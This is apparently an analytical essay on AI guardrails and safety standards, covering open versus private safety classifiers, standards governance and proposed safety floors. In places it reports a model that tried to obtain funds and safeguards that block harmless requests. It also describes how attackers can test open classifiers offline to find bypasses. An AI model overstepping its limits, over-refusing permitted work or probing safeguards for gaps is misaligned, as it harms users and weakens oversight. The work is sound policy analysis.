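When a proprietary guardrail fails, it is usually clear who is to blame. Suppose a forum uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and misses a violent threat. The model may have misapplied the policy, or the forum may have written the policy badly or screened only some posts to save money. OpenAI and the forum could each blame the other. If Claude gives someone dangerous instructions in Anthropic's own app, Anthropic is responsible, because it trained the model, wrote the rules and ran the classifier. In June, the US government dealt with a single company, which could act for every user at once.

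Shared components don't have to make responsibility unclear, though. The forum chose the open model and decided how to use it, so it can answer for those choices. Some standards make responsibility easier to trace. For example, the FIDO Alliance's scheme for agents would tie each purchase to the person who authorised it.

Knowing which company to ask also doesn't guarantee an answer. In 2026, Rep. Casar's office published his follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents involving its models. The letter lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether there had been other incidents, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how one of its models had tried to obtain funds. Although the responsible company was known, a member of Congress still could not establish what had happened, because the company held the records.

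### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

A private classifier is harder to attack because the attacker has no copy to study and has to send every attempt to the owner, who can log it, look for patterns and close the account. By contrast, someone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can test as many messages as they like without OpenAI or anyone else noticing.

Cryptographers have long been suspicious of arguments for secrecy. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its design from the enemy. Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now state it more generally, is that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The design of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, is public. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys.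 An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can immediately replace it and keep using the same cipher.

The nearest thing a learned classifier has to a cipher's key is its weights, which the owner can keep private while publishing the design. They make a poor key because replacing them means retraining, and a new classifier trained on similar examples will probably share many of the old one's mistakes. The weights also don't stay fully secret in use, because each verdict reveals a little about where the classifier draws the line. Security therefore depends on how much time and skill an attacker needs to find a mistake. Developers can't calculate this in advance as they can for a cipher, so they have to estimate it by paying people to look for mistakes.

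Defenders of secrecy are right that publishing a classifier's weights, unlike publishing AES, makes it less secure. But Kerckhoffs's worry still applies. A guardrail that works only while it stays secret can fail suddenly after a leak, and its owner may be the last to find out. A cautious developer would keep the weights private but test the classifier as if attackers already had them.

Experts interviewed in *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) disagreed mainly about how useful secrecy is. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said that releasing the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard would make it and similar safeguards easier to bypass. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "short-term pain" followed by defences that are much harder to defeat. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought that determined attackers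 would succeed anyway, so developers might as well have good free tools against everyone else. Researchers have bypassed both open and closed safeguards, and attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. One company's secrecy therefore gives limited protection if attackers can practise on a similar system elsewhere.

Anthropic's practice is a compromise. Cunningham and colleagues published the design of the system, the formula for training the probe and even the weighting of the two scores, but Anthropic did not release the trained classifiers.

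### The two systems compared

The published figures for constitutional classifiers and gpt-oss-safeguard barely overlap.

| | Constitutional classifiers, as tested by Cunningham and colleagues | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Label text under any written policy |
| Published | Method and test results | Weights in two sizes, a user guide and test results |
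| Attack testing | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, with one high-risk vulnerability | None reported for its use as a classifier |
| Accuracy on labelled text | No comparable figure | 46.3% on OpenAI's hardest test, for the larger model |
| Real traffic refused | 0.05% of queries | No figure |
| Computing cost | 3.5% of the cost of Anthropic's previous classifiers | No figure, but OpenAI warns that it can be slow and expensive |

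OpenAI's 46.3% score understates how often the model applies a single policy correctly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model had to apply several policies to each text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right about 46% of the time.

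That report also provides a rare comparison between an open guardrail and its private counterpart. Safety Reasoner, the version that OpenAI uses internally, had an advantage on the same test of OpenAI's own policies, where it scored 52.2%, but little or none on two public datasets. For those datasets, OpenAI used the F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 100%. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, the larger open model scored 82.9% and Safety Reasoner scored 82.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, the open model scored 79.3% and Safety Reasoner scored 81.3%.

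OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works only from the written policy. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when examples are scarce, the subject is subtle and speed matters less than an explanation. At OpenAI, smaller classifiers first select what Safety Reasoner examines, much as Anthropic's probe does for its second classifier. Even so, Maginative reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches.

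Anthropic's classifiers have become much cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first version, reported that it refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the previous system in the table added about that much, the new one would add less than 1%.

Safeguards have triggered more often for customers of Anthropic's most capable models than the 0.05% figure suggests. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That rate is per session, while the 0.05% is per query. At 0.05% per query, a session of 50 unrelated queries would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one refusal. Fable's classifiers also cover more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

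The margin has narrowed since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users of the updated models could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) used Anthropic's own results to calculate the remaining loss in performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the two models share the same weights. Paddo attributes the gap to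 cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic measured how hard its classifiers are to break, and OpenAI measured how accurately its model applies a policy, so these results don't show whether the closed system or the open one is safer. To compare them, a buyer would have to run the same tests on both, but only OpenAI's model can be tested freely.

### What outsiders can check

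The most serious objection to private guardrails is that the public has to take the owner's word for how well they work. Anthropic does pay security researchers to report weaknesses, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new classifiers in June and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." But most customers and independent researchers can only send requests to the finished product and see what it blocks.

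In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that such testing would probably never have found. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that from May 2025 until April 2026 the company's biological-weapons classifiers failed to run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic that the classifiers should have flagged.

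Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and that all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

Open weights would not have revealed this either, because even an excellent public classifier can be switched off. Outsiders would have needed an audit or mandatory outage reports to see where the classifier was running. People learned of the problem because Anthropic told them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credited the company with revealing alarming facts that "it did not have to disclose", but noted that his favourable view assumed it had not left out the worst. Readers of a voluntary report can't check that assumption, and a company that discloses nothing may look safer than one that reports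 its failures.

Anthropic has itself asked for common rules on part of this problem. After the June suspension, it said its own tests showed that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the government had judged it serious enough to restrict the model, and the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale that would score each bypass on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. Companies could use the scale to report failures in comparable terms while keeping their classifiers private.

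## The case that open standards bring risks of their own

Several of the companies drafting that scale sell AI models, so they are helping to write the test that others will use to judge them. For example, a company whose safeguards have easily discovered weaknesses would benefit if the scale gave little weight to ease of discovery. The scale may still be fair, and few outsiders know enough to write a better one. But arrangements like this make some people wary of shared standards, even some who have a low opinion of private guardrails.

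Critics mainly worry that large companies will write rules to suit themselves, that committees will work too slowly to keep up with the technology, that companies will meet only the minimum requirements, and that buyers will mistake a certificate for evidence of safe behaviour.

### Who has a vote at the Agentic AI Foundation

Anyone can read MCP and build on it for free, but a say in running the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts it, can be expensive. The foundation has four membership tiers.

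| Tier | Fee | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight members at most) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board, and direct input on strategy, policy and new projects |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people to committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | May take part in community work, with no vote or board seat |

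These fees are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more. Eight companies hold all the Platinum places: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An earlier version of the benefits, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, listed "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" for Platinum members only. The foundation had 190 members in May (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), so the Platinum members, about 4% of the total, held eight of the nine board seats that the tiers provide for. Shopify's Zhong Wu represents the Gold members.

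Nalley (2026), who chairs the foundation's board and works for AWS, describes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* how the foundation takes on new projects. A Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member sets the requirements and reviews proposals. Its chair comes from Anthropic and its co-chair from Microsoft. If a small company proposed a rival to MCP, the committee reviewing it would therefore be chaired by an employee of Anthropic, which created MCP.

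When the Agentic AI Foundation launched, someone on a mailing list of W3C, the web's main standards body, called it "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their administrative staff. This fairly answers the complaint about fees, but it doesn't explain why eight companies should have permanent seats.

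Open participation is a better answer, up to a point. Nalley reports that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, which the foundation records, and that members of every tier can join its seven working groups, which cover subjects such as security, identity and regulation. In February 2026 only Platinum and Gold members chaired these groups, though the foundation now lists Silver members as also eligible. A university can therefore argue for a stricter rule in a working group, but it has no vote if the proposal reaches the board.

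The foundation's best defence is that its board doesn't write MCP. When Anthropic donated the protocol, the project announced that the board would handle budgets, membership and new projects, while MCP's maintainers would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP's governance rules give technical roles to individuals and reserve none for companies. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers must record their decisions and the discussion behind them.

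Most of those people still work for the same few companies. The protocol has two Lead Maintainers and six Core Maintainers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) and Nalley's article identify five of the eight as employees of Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft or OpenAI. One of them, OpenAI's Nick Cooper, also sits on the foundation's board. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and have no term limits. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, although two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then agree. Outsiders' main protection is the licence, which lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately, but a copy would be of little use unless the big AI products supported it.

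A few companies could therefore steer the foundation to suit themselves, though this isn't evidence that they have. The risk is modest for a message format, because the companies and their users both want tools to connect. It would be greater for a safety baseline, because the companies voting on it would also have to pay to meet it.

### Who drafts Europe's AI standards

European standards can have legal force, so it matters more who writes them. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from recognised standards bodies. If a company follows one, authorities assume it has met the corresponding part of the law (a "presumption of conformity"). This applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the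 EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the law requires a hiring tool to be accurate and the standard sets out how to measure accuracy, the people who choose the measurement have a large say in how well the law protects applicants.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The national bodies that work on AI standards appoint experts to JTC 21 and vote on its finished standards. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts in France's national body, 50% in the UK's and 58% in the Netherlands'. The group also complained that large technology companies were overrepresented in JTC 21 itself.

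In a February 2026 reply, the European Commission cited a survey that appears to show the opposite. A JTC 21 task group sent the committee's experts a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two findings could both be right, because they cover different groups of people. The "independents" might also include consultants with technology companies as clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

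Outsiders can't settle the matter because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login, the committee's membership list doesn't include employers, and its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission has no official statistics either. It also refuses to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, arguing that they would exclude companies that make AI systems and have technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a reasonable argument for including those companies, but it does little to justify keeping their names private.

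The EU does fund some groups that counterbalance large companies in standards-setting. On average, it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. This money has to cover their work on standards of every kind, yet ETUC's share is about the price of one Platinum membership at the Agentic AI Foundation.

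Even so, the funding has given these groups some influence. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management standards, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC runs the task group that carried out the survey. ECOS mostly just follows the work. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

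Everyone else can object during public comment, but only once there is a complete draft. Until then, CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling to apply only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. On that reading, citizens have a right to see the finished standard, but not the earlier drafts or the minutes that would show who changed it.

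Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her decision, dated November 25. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still suggested ways for the Commission to press them to be more open. The decision makes it harder to argue that industry can simply write its own law, since the Commission can reject the result. But rejecting a standard would further delay a process that is already very late.

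### Three years for one standard

Most of the European dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The last column shows MCP over the same period.

| Date | Standards for the EU AI Act | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards | |
| 2024 | EU publishes the Act in July | Anthropic launches MCP |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss their first deadline | |
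| August 2025 | They miss an extended deadline | |
| October 2025 | They adopt exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026 | |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules | Fourth release |
| Mid-2026 | EU adopts the postponement | Draft of the fifth release in May, final version in July |
| October 2026 | First standard appears, on quality management; the rest remain in development | |

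The EU delayed parts of the law partly because the standards were late, according to the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. High-risk rules for uses such as hiring were postponed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI built into products that the EU already regulates will apply from August 2, 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time", because the postponement leaves in place what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. People who support those demands may object to the delay because job applicants will wait longer for protection.

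General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

Attempts to speed up the work have made the first worry worse. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes measures that would have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and "serious unintended consequences". A small group can agree faster partly because it has fewer members who might disagree. Choosing experts who are already active also favours organisations that can afford to send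 someone to every meeting.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform European standard-setting in general. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and easier access for small firms. It would also clarify when it can issue "common specifications", technical rules that serve as a back-up when a standard isn't ready. Four years is still a long time in AI. MCP didn't exist when the Commission requested the AI Act standards in 2023.

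MCP has moved much faster. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the July version as the protocol's fifth release, and all five came out in less than two years. A draft of the July version came out on May 21 and the final text on July 28, so developers had almost ten weeks to try the draft and object.

This speed has also caused problems. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) explains that the July release removed the persistent session between an application and a tool, so each request must now carry all the information needed to handle it. Companies that had relied on sessions had to rebuild their systems. More importantly, MCP's maintainers have an easier job than JTC 21. They decide how software exchanges messages, and programmers can quickly see whether a new format works. JTC 21 has to decide what counts as adequate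 human oversight or acceptable bias. Honest people disagree about these questions, and running code can't settle them. MCP shows that open standards needn't be slow, but it gives little reason to expect an equally fast standard for safe behaviour.

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that slow standards would be less harmful if they set performance requirements and explained how to test them. He cites an Australian government body's warning that technology-specific rules "can quickly become outdated". For the shared drive, a technology-specific rule might require every agent to run in a sandbox, while a performance rule might limit how often an agent permanently deletes a file without consent during a set of test tasks. Under the performance rule, developers could replace the sandbox with something better without waiting for a new standard. The tests would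 still become less reliable over time, especially if developers trained their agents on similar tasks.

Another answer is to make standards expire. MCP labels each version with its date, and the July release introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, developers get at least twelve months before a retired feature is removed. One feature being retired is "roots", which points tools at particular folders. Wasi and colleagues likewise want their risk manifests to have numbered versions, with modules that standards bodies can update separately.

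Expiry works well for MCP because a replacement is ready before the old version expires. A safety baseline with a fixed end date would be riskier. Suppose a rule requiring agents to confirm deletions expired after two years, and its replacement was as late as the European standards. Companies would have no common rule until the committee finished. The committee could keep the old rule in force until then, but then it wouldn't really expire. A mandatory review date would be safer, though only useful if the committee kept to it.

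### When the minimum becomes the target

Critics fear that a safety baseline will become a ceiling, because companies get a reward for reaching it and nothing for going further.

Suppose three vendors sell agents that wrongly delete a file in 10, 4 and 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A new standard allows at most 5, and vendors that comply can display a badge. The worst vendor has to halve its error rate, which clearly helps its customers. But if buyers look only at the badge, the other two have less reason to pay for extra safety. If all three end up at the limit, the best agent will make five times as many mistakes as before, and the average across vendors will still be 5 in 10,000.

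The standard causes this only if the best vendor kept its error rate low mainly to attract buyers and the badge stops buyers from seeing the difference. A vendor that fears lawsuits or cares about its customers' files may keep its error rate low anyway. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because of its own view of the danger, not to earn a badge. Publishing each vendor's error rate alongside the pass mark would also help, because buyers could still favor the vendor with 1 error in 10,000. The transparent testing methods Yoo calls for would make those figures comparable.

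The presumption of conformity could discourage improvement in another way. European companies don't have to use harmonised standards, but a company that chooses a different method has to show for itself that it meets the law. If it invents a better test for bias than the one in the standard, it may have to run both tests or argue its case with regulators. Using only the standard's weaker test would be cheaper and legally safer. The Commission describes this legal certainty as the benefit companies seek when they follow a standard.

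That AI companies in Europe will stop at the minimum is still a prediction, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet and most of the standards don't exist. The objection is also weaker where current practice is poor. If all three vendors in the example had started at 10 errors, a limit of 5 would have helped every customer, even if no vendor ever did better than that.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

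ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires an "AI management system", which consists mostly of policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and regular internal reviews. A company can hire an independent auditor to check these and issue a certificate.

Suppose a law firm wants an agent to tidy its shared drive and chooses a vendor with this certificate. The auditor has checked that the vendor assesses risks such as accidental deletion, puts someone in charge of them and reviews incidents, but hasn't measured how often the agent deletes the wrong file. The vendor could also switch to a new model after the audit and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own procedures for the change. Such changes are frequent. Anthropic, for example, updated Fable within about three months of its launch. The firm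 would learn something useful about how the vendor works, but it would still need to test the agent.

An ISO certificate is useful to a buyer who understands its limits, but a busy buyer may see "ISO certified" on a sales page and decide that testing is unnecessary.

The Commission has refused to treat ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient even for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It concluded that the standard and the Act have different aims and "foundational differences" in what they mean by risk. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. For a company that sells hiring software, a flaw that unfairly rejects older applicants is a risk in the first sense if it could lead to lawsuits or lost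 customers, but in the second sense even if nobody ever finds out. ISO/IEC 42001 also asks companies to assess how their systems affect people, so the difference is one of emphasis, but the Commission thought it large enough to need a separate European standard.

That separate standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, so Europe has finished a standard for how companies organise their work before any for how their systems should perform. The CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, could create false confidence in the same way. Euronews quotes a critic who warned that an AI system could carry the mark and still be biased.

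The Commission's review should catch some of this. Its checklist calls for reproducible tests and for requirements about a product's design and properties, not its maker's competence. When officials applied it to the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. If the finished standards meet these criteria, compliance with them will give buyers better evidence about a system's behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can.

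Process audits can still find failures that product tests miss, such as Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers being off for months on its contractor platforms.

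## The case for a common safety floor with separate implementations

Audits and product tests are only useful once someone has decided what counts as safe enough. Supporters of a middle position want developers to agree on little more than a safety baseline, often called a floor, and how to measure whether a system meets it. Each developer would then build its own guardrails and could exceed the baseline. In theory, developers could still fit guardrails closely to their products and update them quickly, as defenders of proprietary guardrails want, and outsiders would have a shared baseline to check systems against.

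### Results and methods

Yoo favours performance standards, which specify a result, whereas design standards specify how to build the product. For biological weapons, a design standard might require a guard model on every answer. A performance standard might require that red-teamers, given 1,000 hours, find no high-risk vulnerability of the kind Cunningham and colleagues counted. Anthropic could try to meet the performance standard with its probe and second classifier, and a competitor could try to meet it by removing dangerous material from its training data.

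Design standards are easier to check, because an inspector only has to see whether the guard model is running. But a developer could comply by running a useless one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to list specific safeguards for each level of danger but has moved towards specifying results. A 2024 revision made the requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The 2026 version recommends that developers make a strong argument for a result, for example that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility creates a problem, because two developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

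*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes a common template for what engineers in aviation and nuclear power call safety cases. A safety case has a claim (the model can't carry out a certain attack), evidence (test results) and an argument that connects them. Developers with different guardrails could use the same template. At present their claims are hard to compare, because two teams may mean different things by "robustness". A template would expose such differences, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. The evidence also goes out of date when a vendor updates a model, sometimes without telling the companies that built products on it.

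### Two games

Whether developers keep an agreement depends partly on what they agree about. In the tables below, developers A and B choose at the same time, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are only illustrative. For a message format, the payoffs might look like this:

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

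If both developers use format 1, switching alone would reduce either one's payoff from 3 to 0, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. Economists call this a coordination game, and it helps explain how MCP could spread without a regulator. The same incentives can keep an industry on a worse format, because two developers who start with format 2 won't switch separately, even though both would prefer format 1.

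Costly safeguards are different:

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts safeguards** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain 1 by cutting safeguards, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither did. This is a social dilemma, and publishing a floor doesn't change the payoffs, but enforcing it can. If an inspector catches a fraction *q* of violations and imposes a fine *F*, keeping the safeguards is the better choice when *q* × *F* is greater than 1. For example, an inspector who catches half of all violations would need a fine above 2.

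Developers release models repeatedly, so they can also punish each other. Suppose each keeps its safeguards until the other cuts, and then cuts for good. A developer that cuts first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If it values each round at *δ* times the one before, keeping the safeguards is at least as good when

3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ ½. A developer that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one has no reason to cut. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing, so a shared way of measuring safeguards could help even before any law enforced a floor.

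The second table exaggerates the conflict for some harms. OpenAI had its own reason to stop GPT-5.6 from deleting files, since customers who lose their work may leave. The table fits catastrophic misuse better, because most victims of a large cyberattack would not be the developer's customers, and the attacker could pick whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

### How the companies' frameworks differ

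Many developers already publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks METR had found by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, testing schedules and conditions for halting a release each appear in nine. Eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu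 AI.

These counts show which subjects a framework covers, not how strict it is. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording of thresholds at three companies. In paraphrase:

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important software flaws | The model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
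| Known biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress speeds up substantially |

OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its own by the harm that would follow, so the same model could cross one and not the other.

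The difference had practical consequences in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten runs, but Anthropic's policy didn't require any response because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models voluntarily.

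### A cyber threshold in dollars

By harmonisation, Anterola and colleagues mean "a common minimum floor together with a shared measurement procedure". For misuse, they propose comparing thresholds by the harm one would expect. For each kind of attack,

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all kinds of attack. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, a service that lets any customer's software send requests to the model.

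Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. The calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and 10% more if a model like Mythos Preview is publicly available. It takes the success rate from the simulated attack, 0.6, and puts the harm at $4 million per success. The extra attempts would then cause

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

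| Release condition | Factor for ransomware | Added ransomware harm | Added harm from all ten kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

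California law counts $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. If that amount is used as a rough yearly limit, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public API allows.

The calculation shows why release conditions belong in a threshold, but its dollar figures are weak. Most of the inputs, including the release factors, are the researchers' own estimates. When they multiplied estimated success rates for each stage of a network attack, they got an overall rate of 8.4%, not 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. But the $12 billion counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model, and their success rate rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI.

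A more basic problem is that the total hardly depends on the ability OpenAI's threshold describes. The total is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, mostly from phishing and other common crimes. Much weaker models would therefore also have exceeded a $1 billion limit.

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor that would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the full simulated attack using at most 100 million tokens per run. No model had done this before 2026. The floor would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. It is not based on the dollar figures.

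A single success would trigger the rule, so a model that succeeds in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. A developer that could choose the number of runs would prefer ten. The proposal sensibly fixes the number of runs, the token budget and the software around the model in advance.

Outsiders could run this test, but checking the release factor would be harder. They would need to know how often impostors pass a company's identity checks and how often attackers evade its monitoring, and the company holds those records. Anterola and colleagues call their floor "verifiable now but not yet enforceable" because no organization has the power to demand such an audit and punish a company that fails it.

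### No floor for biological weapons

The three companies' wording is closer on biological weapons, but the evidence is worse. Anterola and colleagues tried to use the same formula, with casualties instead of dollars, but couldn't responsibly fill in its values. Cyberattacks leave breach reports and other records that researchers can use to check an estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that *N* is close to zero, nobody has observed *P* for the whole process, and *h* is hypothetical.

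A good test for a common safety floor would still be hard for the best models, have support from several organisations and cover the whole process an attacker would go through, but no existing biological test does all three. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52%, against about 22% for experts, but an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, which the test doesn't measure.

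In Anthropic's trials with human participants, scores for laboratory plans were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

Anthropic (2026) said capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but thought its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

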